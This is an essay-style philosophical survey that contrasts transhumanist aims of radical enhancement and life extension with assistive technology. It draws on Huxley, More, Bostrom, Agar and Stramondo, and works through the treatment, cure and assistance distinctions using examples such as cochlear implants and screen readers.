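# Transhumanism: fundamental change to human capacities versus assistive technology

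## What transhumanism proposes and what assistive technology is

Transhumanism is the view that it is possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally, especially through technologies that end ageing and greatly increase human capacities. It is also a small international movement with its own organisations, conferences and declaration of principles. Assistive technology consists of products and services that help people with impairments function and take part in daily life, such as wheelchairs, hearing aids, spectacles and software.

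A screen reader turns the text on a computer screen into speech or braille. It doesn't change a blind office worker's eyes, but when it works well, she can read her email, fill in forms and do her job much as her sighted colleagues do. The program gives her access to things other people already do every day, whereas a man who hopes to live for centuries wants something no human being has ever had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* quotes a letter in which Benjamin Franklin, curious to see America a hundred years on, wished he could lie in a cask of Madeira with a few friends until the sun brought him back to life. Franklin was perhaps half joking, and he thought the technique was beyond his century. *Humanity's End*, by the philosopher Nicholas Agar, argues against writers who now seriously propose adding thousands of years to a human life.

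### From Huxley to the Declaration

The word "transhumanism" is older than the movement. The British biologist Julian Huxley used it as the title of a 1957 essay, which the journal *Ethics in Progress* reprinted in 2015. Huxley starts from the idea that evolution has become conscious of itself in human beings. This makes humanity managing director "of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", a role it didn't ask for and can't refuse. Its job, he wrote, is to realise human possibilities as fully as possible, and he thought the species had barely begun. He believed that even the luckiest people live far below their capacity, and that most develop only a small fraction of what they could be.

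His remedies were mild. He wanted teaching that brings out the music and mathematics in ordinary children, towns that are not ugly, and techniques of spiritual experience that people could learn as they learn dancing or tennis. He also wanted "quality of people, not mere quantity", which sounds more troubling because he supported eugenics. He did not propose to alter anyone's body. He defined the new belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", where transcending means bringing out possibilities that human nature already holds.

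The modern transhumanist movement starts from a definition Max More wrote in 1990 and repeats in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. More is a philosopher who launched the magazine *Extropy* with Tom W. Bell in 1988. His definition covers philosophies of life that seek to use science and technology to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations". More says humanists rely on education and culture to refine human nature, whereas transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits set by biology and genes. He thinks we owe human nature no allegiance because it is "just one point along an evolutionary pathway", and that people who apply technology to themselves thoughtfully and boldly enough can become "something no longer accurately described as human". He expects such beings to be free of disease and ageing, to think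 far better than we do, and to have much more choice of bodily form, which transhumanists call morphological freedom.

Huxley's transhumanist realises human nature while More's leaves it behind, but the contrast is a little less clean than the two definitions suggest. Huxley ends his essay by predicting that believers in transhumanism will bring the species to a way of living as remote from ours as ours is from that of Pekin man, a fossil human from near Beijing whom scientists now assign to another species, *Homo erectus*. It is hard to see how man remains man after so much change. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) suggests that this tension arises because Huxley was trying to join the humanist idea that people have a core essence or potential to the evolutionary idea that they are a work in progress. More kept only the second idea. More also uses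 "technology" broadly enough to include the design of organisations and psychological methods, so some of Huxley's schools and towns would qualify.

More did not get the idea from Huxley. By More's account, the movement coined the word independently, and Huxley's use of it came to light only years later. More traces the idea of going beyond the human form back through the Marquis de Condorcet, who suggested in 1795 that the span between birth and natural decay might one day have no assignable limit. Russell Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, points to J. D. Bernal's 1929 manifesto, *The World, the Flesh, and the Devil*. Bernal expected people to extend their tools into living matter itself, and thought humanity might then split in two, one part "developing a fully balanced humanity, the other groping unsteadily beyond it". Huxley's view roughly matches the first part and More's the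 second.

More's circle had the Extropy Institute, and in 1998 the World Transhumanist Association was founded. It was later renamed Humanity+ and is still the movement's central body. In the same year, twenty-two people, including More and Bostrom, wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). It has since been revised by others, and the board of Humanity+ adopted it in March 2009. The current text has eight points. The first two propose overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering and confinement to planet Earth, on the ground that humanity's potential is "still mostly unrealized", a view close to Huxley's. The next several points warn that new technologies could destroy most or all of what people value, and call for research into these risks and for policy that respects autonomy and the interests of people everywhere. The seventh extends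 concern to all sentient beings, including animals and any future artificial minds. The eighth favours wide personal choice over techniques "to assist memory, concentration, and mental energy", life extension, reproductive technologies and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them.

Most later writers use the definition in *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), published by the World Transhumanist Association. As More quotes it, transhumanism is a movement which holds that it is possible and desirable to use reason for "fundamentally improving the human condition", above all through technologies that eliminate ageing and greatly enhance human capacities. A companion definition also describes transhumanism as a field of study that includes the dangers of those technologies. The main definition closely follows a draft that More (1998) posted to a mailing list that October.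 The only substantive addition is a call to make the technologies widely available; More's draft does not address who should get them.

Beyond this common core, transhumanists disagree. Politically, they range from libertarians to social liberals who call themselves "technoprogressive". Max More doubts that any list of necessary and sufficient conditions would satisfy everyone who uses the label. He insists that transhumanism commits nobody to a timetable, and that critics misread transhumanists when they accuse them of wanting perfect people, since the aim is improvement without an end point. In his account, all transhumanists support personal choice in the use of technology on oneself.

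### Posthuman capacities and two sizes of enhancement

"Greatly enhance" is vague, and so is "posthuman", a word Bostrom thinks causes more confusion than clarity. To argue that a posthuman life could be good he had to pin it down. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity. A posthuman capacity is a general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" who has no new technology to help. He counts three general central capacities:

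- Healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in body and mind. Extra decades spent bedridden would not extend it.
- Cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention, and also special faculties such as the ability to understand music, humour, spirituality or mathematics.
- Emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond with fitting feeling to events and to other people.

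Bostrom's definition measures against the best that any living person can reach, rather than the average. A drug that gave a forgetful man the memory of a champion would therefore leave him human in this sense, however much it changed his life. A single posthuman capacity is enough, so a woman who stayed vigorous to the age of three hundred would be posthuman even if she thought and felt just as people do today. The list of capacities does not include the senses or the limbs. Bostrom does not claim that nothing else matters, but an artificial eye that could see infrared light would not by itself make its owner posthuman.

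Bostrom then argues that some possible posthuman ways of being would be very good, and that it could be very good for most people now alive to become posthuman in one of those ways. He concedes that other posthuman lives might be wretched, and he sets aside questions of feasibility, cost and effects on society. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, names the desirability of becoming posthuman as a key premise of transhumanism, so Bostrom's second claim is close to the centre of the programme. Bostrom uses the word "transhuman" for beings whose capacities are between ours and a full posthuman's.

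Enhancement is the wider term. Blackford uses it for technological interventions that raise capacities that are not diseased, injured or otherwise impaired, whether or not the result is within the normal range for the species. He admits the line is approximate. Agar distinguishes moderate from radical enhancement, a division that has become standard in this debate. Moderate enhancement raises a person's important traits to a level "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". Genetic modification that gave someone the prowess of today's elite athletes would be moderate. Radical enhancement raises traits to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible. Agar's examples are an intellect that dramatically surpasses Albert Einstein's, athletic powers far beyond the sprinter Usain Bolt's, and a life much longer than that of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997.

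Agar endorses moderate enhancement and rejects radical enhancement. He thinks enhancement is generally good but that people can have too much of it. According to a review of his later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he acknowledges that the boundary between the two is soft. Blackford's example of a hard case is a drug that let someone run 100 metres in 9.2 seconds, which could fall on either side. Internal machinery that let a person run like a cheetah would clearly be radical, and Agar aims his argument at cases of that sort.

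Bostrom's illustration crosses Agar's line partway through. He asks the reader to imagine changing by stages. At first your skin grows more elastic, a minor knee complaint clears up, difficult books begin to make sense and old friends find you better company. So far, Bostrom says, your capacities have improved "only within the natural human range". By your 170th birthday, forty-eight years past Calment's record, you speak a language descended from English in which you can share thoughts that today's humans could not think, and you listen to music that is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad Muzak. Agar could welcome the early stages but would refuse the later ones. The story includes a cure (the knee), a moderate enhancement and a radical one, and the person living it need not notice where each begins.

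### What assistive technology is

Health bodies and standards committees define assistive technology, which has no movement or manifesto behind it. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses the term for organised knowledge and skills related to assistive products, together with the associated systems and services. WHO's *Assistive technology*, an overview from its European office, defines an assistive product as "any external product" whose main purpose is to maintain or improve a person's functioning and independence, and thereby their well-being. WHO sorts these products into six domains: mobility, vision, hearing, communication, cognition and self-care. They include software such as screen readers, which fall under vision.

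According to ISO's international classification, *Assistive products* (2022), the purpose of these products is to "optimize functioning and reduce disability". The classification excludes medicines, guide dogs, personal assistance and implanted devices. A hearing aid is therefore an assistive product, but a cochlear implant, which surgeons place partly inside the skull, is not, although both wearers may want the same thing, to follow a conversation. The literature on enhancement, by contrast, deals overwhelmingly with interventions that make biological changes in bodies and brains, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015). Assistance would therefore appear to stay outside the body and enhancement to go inside it. That distinction may be adequate for classifying products, but it reveals little about why people want them.

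Neither official definition sets an upper limit, since "improve" and "optimize" have no built-in stopping point. WHO's definition of a product, read literally, does not require that the user have an impairment. WHO ties these products to ordinary human life elsewhere, when it describes their purpose. In its global overview, also called *Assistive technology*, it says they enable people to live "healthy, productive, independent and dignified lives" and to take part in education, work and civic life. It adds that the United Nations convention on the rights of persons with disabilities recognises access to them as a human right. That right is far from met, as WHO estimates in *Improving access to Assistive Technology* that 2.5 billion people need at least one such product.

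Both that phrase and Bostrom's account of healthspan include "healthy" and "productive". To this extent, transhumanists and WHO do not seem to disagree much about what is good for people. They differ over the standard, which for WHO is the life other people in the same society already lead, with its schools, jobs and elections. A product succeeds when its user can join in. Bostrom starts from the best any human has managed and wants to go far beyond it.

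### Two models of disability, and a name for the critics

Whether a screen reader repairs something in its user or in her surroundings depends on what disability is, and there are two standard accounts. The medical model locates disability in the individual's body. Our office worker is disabled because her eyes do not work, and the obvious response is to treat them or, failing that, to compensate for them. The social model, which disabled activists and scholars developed as an alternative, locates disability in a society that fails to accommodate such a body. On this account she has an impairment, blindness, but she is disabled by a web form whose buttons have no labels her software can read. If the buttons were labelled, she would be just as blind but less disabled. The ISO phrase "reduce disability" fits this model, since nothing in the classification cures anyone. The two models differ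 on what a technology ought to change, and the difference will matter whenever a transhumanist describes disability as one more limit to overcome.

Transhumanism's best-known opponents are bioconservatives, who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, describes opinion on enhancement as a range from transhumanism to bioconservatism, though he admits this is crude. He counts the bioethicist Leon Kass, the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, the lawyer George Annas and the environmental writer Bill McKibben among the bioconservatives; Blackford adds the philosopher Michael Sandel. The label comes from their critics and covers people with little else in common, some religious and some not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost no one in the enhancement debate rejects new medical tools for healing.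 A bioconservative can fully support screen readers and still think it is a mistake to hope to live for centuries.

### Degree, kind or aim

Is that a consistent position? It depends on how the transhumanist programme differs from assistance, and there are three candidate answers.

Transhumanism and assistive technology might differ only in degree. *From Human to Posthuman*, an essay in the online magazine *Telepolis*, presents pacemakers, artificial joints and contact lenses as the beginning of a process that continues through artificial retinas towards synthetic neurons. In *What is Transhumanism?*, Bostrom argues that writing, printing and modern medicine have already changed what people are, as well as how they live. If this is right, someone who accepts contact lenses has accepted the principle behind transhumanism, and must explain why they would stop at any particular point.

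The difference might instead be one of kind, as it must be if More is right that people could become something we could no longer accurately call human. Agar's rejection of radical enhancement also requires a difference in kind, at least in what the changes are worth to the people who undergo them. A blurred boundary does not by itself rule this out, because there can still be clear cases on both sides. But anyone who draws the line has to show that something of value changes there, beyond a mere increase in degree. If they can, the good that wheelchairs and hearing aids do is not evidence for transhumanism.

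The remaining possibility is that the two differ in what a person wants the technology for. This fits the opening pair well, since one of them wants to take part in the human world as it is and the other wants to exceed what that world has so far allowed. But this distinction sorts purposes rather than devices, and one person can have both purposes. A blind woman may want her screen reader and also want to live three hundred years. The technology also doesn't always show which purpose it serves. WHO lists devices that support memory among its examples of assistive products, and Baily and colleagues want people to be free to use techniques that assist memory. A patient with early dementia and a healthy student preparing for an examination could be using the same memory aid.

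## Where assistance, cure and enhancement divide

The patient and the student may want the same memory aid for different reasons, and it also affects them differently, bringing her back towards what she could once do and taking him past what he could already do. So technologies might be classified by their effects, with cure and enhancement differing in how far they take a person. Cure and assistance differ in whether they remove the underlying condition. An antibiotic rids the lungs of pneumonia, whereas a wheelchair gets a paralysed woman across town but leaves her spinal injury as it was. Philosophers have proposed rules for drawing one border or the other, and some would rather draw neither.

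Bioconservatives need at least one such rule to work. In *Human Enhancement Ethics*, the introduction to a collection they edited, Bostrom and Savulescu (2008) point out that shoes can count as an enhancement of the feet and a notepad as an enhancement of memory, since it is far from obvious why it matters whether a phone number is in the pocket or in the brain. If all technology counts as enhancement, nobody can sensibly oppose enhancement as such. They therefore ask critics for a line that marks a moral difference and picks out more than an arbitrary collection, even if the line is vague.

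### Normal function

The best-known rule for separating treatment from enhancement rests on normal function. The philosopher Christopher Boorse developed the idea in the 1970s as a theory of health, in which a healthy person can do what is statistically typical for their species, age and sex. Norman Daniels applied it to justice. He argues that illness denies people opportunities they would otherwise have, so a just society owes its members care that keeps them near normal function. In *Normal Functioning and the Treatment-Enhancement Distinction* (2000), Daniels describes treatment as preventing, curing or easing conditions that we view as diseases or disabilities, and enhancement as improving a condition that we view as a normal function or feature of our species.

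The distinction between treatment and enhancement works for most everyday medicine. Steroids that restore an allergic man's breathing are treatment, and so is surgery on a cyclist's injured ankle. The same operation on a healthy ankle, to give the cyclist a competitive edge, is enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses the ankle example, concludes that there are no enhancement technologies as such, only enhancing uses. As a result, developers of almost any enhancement can find patients it would treat and market it as a medicine.

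Height is a harder case for the distinction between treatment and enhancement. *Enhancement as Nothing More than Advantageous Bodily and Mental States* (2016), a post on BMJ Blogs, compares two equally short people, one whose growth was stunted by a benign brain tumour and one whose parents were short. Growth hormone would be treatment for the first and enhancement for the second, although both have the same trouble reaching shelves. The New Atlantis' *Human Growth Hormone and the Measure of Man* describes a similar pair of boys and quotes Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler, who see something "morally arbitrary" in addressing disadvantages that come from disease while ignoring those that come from a poor but normal share of abilities. Since Daniels is one of the four, the difficulty is not recognised only by people who reject his rule.

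The rule can also count the larger benefit as treatment. In an example from *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, a woman's healthy intelligence is two standard deviations above the average, or 130 on a typical IQ scale, and a disease has lowered it. Curing her is therapy, though it takes her further above everyone else. A man starts two standard deviations below the average, and an intervention that raises him to one below, or 85, is an enhancement.

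*Ethical Issues in Enhancement* (2000) describes a piano tuner who injures his hand. After months of therapy he recovers what his therapists call normal function, and they consider him cured, but he can no longer tune pianos. Restoring his old skill might be possible, at a cost of millions of dollars. Some versions of the rule would help him by measuring each patient against his or her own earlier level. But if an injured champion has a claim to treatment that restores championship form, the encyclopedia's entry argues, then raising everyone else to that form ought to count as health care too. Only capacities that no human has ever had would still count as enhancement, which is roughly where Bostrom begins to speak of posthumans.

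Vaccines pose a different problem, because they raise a healthy person's resistance to disease above its normal level, yet almost everyone regards them as proper medicine. A common solution is to count an intervention as treatment if it targets a disease that a doctor could diagnose, or one that threatens the patient. This definition includes vaccines, along with a hypothetical genetic "vaccine" that gave people better than normal protection against muscle damage. But it depends on what counts as a disease, and the medical profession has often found new diseases when there was demand for a remedy. Cosmetic surgeons already justify some of their work as relief for psychological suffering. Letting the profession decide what counts as treatment has the same weakness.

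The line between treatment and enhancement is still intelligible. Doctors can find out who has a tumour, and an insurer may reasonably use a rule like this to decide what to pay for. But the rule is a poor guide to who needs help or how much good a change would do. It also sets a very low threshold for enhancement, since even a hormone that brings a healthy but very short boy to average height counts. Agar's radical enhancement begins far higher, beyond anything humans have achieved, and erasing the line between treatment and enhancement would not move that threshold.

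### Mode and level

Anita Silvers, a philosopher of disability, distinguished the mode of a function, which is how a person performs it, from its level, which is how well she performs it. This distinction helps explain how a wheelchair differs from a cure, which the idea of normal function alone does not. Reading with the eyes is the normal mode. Someone who reads braille or listens to a screen reader uses another mode, but if she is adept, her speed and comprehension may be normal or better. Silvers used the distinction to criticize Daniels, who in her view gives restoring the normal mode priority over raising the level, so that a prosthesis or a pair of lenses would be provided only when doctors cannot cure.

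In *The Distinction Between Curative and Assistive Technology* (2019), the philosopher Joseph Stramondo separates cure from assistance by the mode of functioning (how a person does something) and its level (how well they do it). A curative technology restores both, at least in part, while an assistive one improves the level through a different mode. After a course of antibiotics, a pneumonia patient breathes the same way as other people and just as easily. A wheelchair user may get around on wheels as well as other people do on foot.

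Separating mode from level also resolves a puzzle about powered wheelchairs. Because the chair does not tire, its user may outlast people on foot over a long day, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether designers should therefore make it slow down and stop where a walker would give up. On a single scale running from disability through normality to enhancement, the user seems to be at both ends. If mode and level are measured separately, her mode of getting about is unusual and her level is high.

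A cochlear implant picks up sound with an external microphone and sends signals to electrodes that stimulate the hearing nerve, bypassing much of the ear. The user hears in a new mode, so this rule makes the implant assistive. A drug developed by the company BioMarin makes the long bones grow more in children with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism. The drug provides no new mode, but the child keeps the genetic condition and many of its other effects, so it looks like an incomplete cure. Stramondo compares the drug to chemotherapy that slows a cancer without ending it.

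Stramondo challenges the mode-and-level rule with a hypothetical implant. Existing brain-computer interfaces have let people with spinal injuries move cursors and mechanical arms. In his example, a quadriplegic man receives an interface that carries signals past his injured spinal cord in both directions, restoring movement and feeling to his whole body. The device sits entirely inside him, needs no maintenance, and has a battery that will outlast him. No observer could tell that he had ever been injured. His level of function is normal, but a computer chip relays the signals between his brain and his limbs, which is no more typical of the species than using a wheelchair. Under the rule, he has an assistive device and remains uncured. Stramondo finds that hard to accept, and so will most people.

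A defender might reply that although the man's nerve fibres are still damaged, his nervous system as a whole works normally and in the normal way. Stramondo responds by asking who chooses how closely to look. Suppose a surgeon rebuilds a patient's torn knee ligament with hamstring tissue and a few screws. The knee as a whole works normally, and we say that she is cured. Years later she needs an artificial knee of metal and plastic, and her leg as a whole still works in the normal way. If she then loses the leg and gets a bionic one that mimics it almost perfectly, her body as a whole walks normally. Anyone who accepts the first two cases as cures but not the bionic leg needs a reason for drawing the line there.

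The objection rules out a sharp line, but it seems to me less damaging to the distinction than Stramondo suggests, because a change of mode can be large or small. Rolling differs from walking at every level of detail, while the imagined implant differs from a healthy spine only at the level of the nerves.

### Inside or outside the body

Another proposal is that a cure becomes part of the body and an assistive device stays outside it, much as ISO's classification leaves out implants. Antibiotics act inside the body, and a donated liver becomes the patient's own. Nobody is the "end user" of a liver, as Stramondo puts it, whereas people do use wheelchairs and screen readers. The imagined spinal implant counts as a cure under this proposal, which seems right. The cochlear implant is hard to classify because it has parts both inside and outside the body.

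Philosophers disagree about what it takes for an object to become part of a body. In *Brain–computer interfaces and disability*, Sean Aas and David Wasserman use the example of a fork. People eating with a fork think about spearing the food, not about moving the fork, so their control of it seems as direct as their control of their fingers. They even feel the food at the fork's tip. Those whom Aas and Wasserman call body conservatives hold that there is still a wide gulf between a tool and a genuine body part, however smoothly someone uses the tool. Body radicals think that our sense of our own bodies is far more flexible and depends on how the brain's various systems treat the object. If philosophers disagree even about forks, the rule will not settle what to say about a mechanical arm that a paralysed woman moves by thought. Aas and Wasserman expect the effect of such devices on attitudes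 to disability to depend partly on whether people come to see them as body parts or as tools.

Even if we agreed on where the body ends, that might not help much in deciding what counts as enhancement. The philosopher Keith Abney compares a tourist who uses Google Translate on his phone with one who has a translation chip in her head. Local people may take her for a fluent speaker but will see him as someone who can use a phone. Wasserman and Campbell (2018), in *A More "Inclusive" Approach to Enhancement and Disability*, reply that looking more enhanced does not give her any greater ability. They think we should judge what people can do together with their surroundings, and count any technology that increases this as an enhancement, even if it never touches the body. That is a reasonable conclusion about ability, but location matters for other reasons, since implants involve surgery and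 are harder to lose than phones.

### Devices that mark their users

Stramondo thinks that all these rules wrongly base the distinction on the form or workings of the device. He proposes instead that assistive technology is technology whose use identifies a person as disabled, while the use of curative technology does not. He draws on the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, who argues that we understand ourselves and each other partly through our culture's stock stories. In those stories the old woman has a stick and the pirate has a peg leg. A 2013 Guinness advertisement relied on them by showing six friends playing wheelchair basketball. Viewers take all six for disabled men until five stand up and walk to the pub with the sixth, who stays in his chair.

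The proposal explains some otherwise puzzling choices. Many people with dwarfism find long walks painful and use motorised mobility scooters. When the Razor, a small folding kick scooter, came out in 2000, a number of them switched to it. Stramondo suggests that they did so at least partly because the Razor did not mark its riders as disabled. More than five million had sold within six months, and most riders were not disabled. Interviewed by Krasniansky in *New technologies are empowering persons with disabilities. But are they Assistive?*, he uses the same test to classify a motorised wheelchair as assistive but not a self-driving car, though both may carry the same passenger, and screen-reading software as assistive but not the laptop it runs on.

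Cochlear implants are the most important test of these distinctions, because Deaf people have argued about them for decades. Many deaf people who use a sign language regard themselves as a cultural group and write "Deaf" with a capital letter. They were alarmed when the popular press greeted the implants as a cure for deafness. In 1991 the National Association of the Deaf in the United States described deaf people as "a linguistic and cultural minority". It argued that society should not biologically change a child to make him or her part of the majority, even if this would lighten the burdens of belonging to a minority. By 2000 the association had softened its position, calling implants a tool for some forms of communication and "not a cure for deafness", and respecting parents' right to choose them. Some people now sign as their main language, consider themselves Deaf and switch on an implant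 when they are among people who don't sign.

The implant works the same way whether its user belongs to a hearing family hoping for a cure or is a Deaf signer. Stramondo argues that it has turned out to be assistive because the culture absorbed it into its picture of deafness, so strangers who see the part behind the ear recognize the wearer as deaf. On his account, individual users cannot decide this for themselves. Someone who thinks of her implant as a cure may grow her hair over it, but anyone who glimpses it will still see her as deaf, because identities depend on shared meanings that no one can change alone.

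Stramondo reaches the opposite conclusion about BioMarin's drug, which he considers clearly not assistive and perhaps partly a cure, because if it works, a child looks somewhat less like someone with dwarfism rather than more. Little People of America, a support and advocacy group, was sceptical of the project and asked researchers to remember the value of dwarfism as part of human diversity. Electrodes in the brain that calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease, but sometimes cause slurred speech, belong in the same category as the drug. The invisible spinal implant he discusses is a complete cure.

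The spinal implant might not remain a cure under Stramondo's account. He says that an artificial leg is still assistive when hidden under long trousers, because people associate such legs with disability whether or not they can see this one. If thousands of people received the spinal implant and the word "implant" came to suggest paralysis, as it now suggests deafness, the device would change from a cure into an aid while doing exactly the same thing in the same body. Stramondo accepts that his categories vary with time and place, as those of formal dress do. This makes them a better guide to how others will treat a user than to what the technology does for her. Conversely, spectacles are external, leave the eye as it was, and are counted by WHO as assistive products, yet in most places few people would think a man disabled because he wears them.

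The proposal also sets no upper limit on a device's performance, which matters more here. Under it, a wheelchair faster than a racehorse would still be assistive because it would still mark its user as disabled.

### Asking only about well-being

Savulescu and his Oxford colleague Guy Kahane would stop arguing about where to draw the borders between assistance, cure and enhancement. *Disability* (Savulescu and Kahane, 2011) defines a disability as any stable physical or psychological property of a person that significantly reduces her well-being in her circumstances, excluding harm caused by other people's prejudice. The property need not be abnormal. The paper defines enhancement as any change in someone's biology or psychology that improves the chances of "leading a good life in the relevant set of circumstances". On this welfarist account, the question about the two very short people is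 whether being short makes their lives worse. If it does, there is a reason to do something about it, whether the cause was a tumour or inheritance.

Savulescu and Kahane say that a reason to intervene does not settle whether to change the person or her surroundings, and that cost, safety, ease and justice should decide. They agree with the social model of disability to this extent, but deny that prejudice and injustice explain all the harm. For example, a deaf person cannot hear music or an approaching tiger, and they think it strained to blame society for the danger from the tiger.

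Whether a condition is a disability then depends on circumstances. Deafness may be an advantage in a noisy place. For an adult whose life and plans are centered on the Deaf community, becoming able to hear might be so painful a transition that hearing would be the disability. A cochlear implant could therefore benefit one deaf person and harm another. On this view, achondroplasia is at most a mild disability once the effects of prejudice are subtracted, so the case for BioMarin's drug would have to rest on what it did for a particular child's life. The imagined spinal implant presents no difficulty, because if it makes the man's life go better, it doesn't matter whether he has been cured or assisted.

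The same reasoning counts many people usually considered healthy as disabled. Asthma, short-sightedness and dyslexia all become mild disabilities. If heart surgery lowers a man's IQ from 160 to 140 and makes him even slightly less likely to achieve his aims, it has disabled him a little, although he is still in the top 2 per cent. Savulescu and Kahane admit that this will sound strange. They also foresee prosthetic legs that outperform natural ones, and conclude that for most people "having a normal leg" would then be a disability. Their definition would also allow ordinary ageing to be called a disability once a drug could slow it, which could make everyone disabled.

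Blackford, writing for the IEET, a think tank friendly to enhancement, objects that the definition covers too much. It counts all good medicine as enhancement, along with sports training, academic study and moral teaching. He says this may be what the word ordinarily means, but then the definition alone doesn't explain why enhancement is controversial. Excluding the effects of prejudice is also awkward. Savulescu and Kahane need the exclusion because otherwise dark skin would be a disability in a racist society. But prejudice lowers people's well-being just as a bad knee does, and well-being was supposed to be all that counted.

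In *A Symmetrical View of Disability and Enhancement*, Campbell and Wasserman consider accounts of this kind and defend a more complex version of typical functioning. Disability scholars also object that both approaches encourage people to regard disabled lives as worse. The welfarist account is most useful here as a reminder that the other rules don't assess whether a change is good for the person who undergoes it. But we can know the reason for a change without knowing how large it is, and transhumanism proposes very large changes.

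### Otto's notebook and the posthuman

If the skin is not an important border, some people may already be posthuman without any change to their bodies. The strongest case against treating the skin as an important border comes from the philosophy of mind. In Clark and Chalmers (1998), *The Extended Mind*, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the address and walks there too. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook plays the same part in his life that memory plays in hers.

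Their argument rests on the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking or remembering if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the person's thinking or remembering. The philosopher Michael Wheeler examines how much of Clark's later defence of the theory depends on this principle. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in the original paper. The first is that an outside object may be part of the system a person thinks with, such as a calculator that a woman keeps clipped to her and uses all the time. The second, which Gertler finds more contentious, is that a person's beliefs may lie entirely outside the brain.

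If Clark and Chalmers are right on both counts, a woman with a phone seems to have a memory that no unaided human could match. Bostrom measures posthuman capacities against what current humans can attain without new technology, so whether she is posthuman depends partly on whether phones count as new. If they don't, current humans can already attain what she has, and her phone does not make her posthuman. If they do, billions of people are already posthuman, and the definition no longer describes something transhumanists are still hoping for.

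Other reasons for saying no are stronger than the date of the invention. Otto's notebook counts as his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it without checking. Little of what a phone can fetch meets these conditions, because its owner has never read most of it and would be unwise to trust all of it. Bostrom also requires the capacity to be general. A calculator is better than any human being at long division, but it doesn't improve its owner's grasp of mathematics, and a phone can show her a proof she can't follow. Even if a notebook can hold a man's beliefs, it can't stop his arteries from ageing, so the parity argument doesn't extend to healthspan.

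These facts about present tools don't show that an external tool could never give someone a posthuman capacity. If a device worn on the belt let its owner follow any argument and share thoughts that nobody else alive could have, and worked as reliably as her own brain, it would be hard to deny that she had a posthuman capacity merely because she could take the device off.

### How much and what kind

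Most of the difficulty with these rules comes from using one line to settle two questions. The first is how much a technology lets a person do, compared with the normal range or with the best that any human has managed. The second is whether she does it in the usual way. Silvers's modes, the skin and perhaps the stories that Stramondo describes concern the second question.

Neither question has a sharp answer. Tests can measure stamina or intelligence, at least roughly, but someone has to decide which capacities count. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, notes that Agar defines enhancement as moving capacities beyond the normal human range. Read literally, that would include a drug that let people gain record amounts of weight. Bostrom avoids this problem by naming his three capacities. Artificial legs that let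 someone outrun any sprinter would therefore be a radical enhancement under Agar's definition, but would not make that person posthuman under Bostrom's.

The answer to one question doesn't settle the other, and the eight technologies below include every combination of answers. A cochlear implant greatly changes how a person hears but doesn't take anyone past the human maximum. A drug that kept people healthy to 150 would take them far past it, yet they would breathe, walk and remember much as they do now. Bostrom points out that even Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, did not stay fully healthy and active all her life, and he takes about 70 as an age to which some people already do. The drug would more than double that. Someone who dislikes transhumanism because it would turn people into machines has no reason on that ground to oppose the drug, and an objection to extraordinary capacities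 doesn't apply to the implant.

| Technology | Does it exceed the human maximum? | Does it change the mode of function? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | No | Barely; the eyes still see, through a lens |
| BioMarin's drug for achondroplasia | No | No; the child's own bones grow more |
| Screen reader | No, though an adept user may read faster than is normal | Yes; the user reads by ear or by touch |
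| Cochlear implant | No | Yes; electrodes stimulate the hearing nerve |
| Stramondo's imagined spinal implant | No | Yes in the nerves, no in the limbs |
| Phone that translates speech | Yes in the number of languages, no in fluency | Yes; software does the translating |
| Prosthetic legs that outrun any sprinter | Yes, though not in one of Bostrom's three capacities | Yes; motors and springs replace muscle |
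| Drug that gives a healthspan of 150 years | Yes, by decades | Hardly; the same organs work for longer |

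## Living far longer

Of the imaginary technologies in that table, the drug that keeps people healthy to 150 comes closest to what most transhumanists want. It is easy to confuse with ordinary medicine, but patients who get hip replacements, hearing aids or drugs to delay heart attacks still age. Transhumanists want ageing to stop, so that a woman of 120 would be as strong and quick as she was at 30. Blackford observes that biomedical researchers increasingly describe ageing as a disease, which would make stopping it a therapy, but he follows the near-consensus that it is enhancement. Under either label, people can still ask whether stopping ageing is desirable or possible.

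### What people already want

Bostrom thinks most people implicitly want to live far longer. He infers this from behaviour such as fitting airbags, seeing doctors and demanding higher pay for dangerous work. Economists use that extra pay to estimate the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 workers each want $700 more a year to do a job that will kill one more of them, together they value one life at $7 million. Bostrom cites $7 million as the median for American workers in their prime, while a European Union study recommended between €0.9 million and €3.5 million. He also cites health economists who estimate that better health raised American living standards in the twentieth century as much as all other growth in consumption combined.

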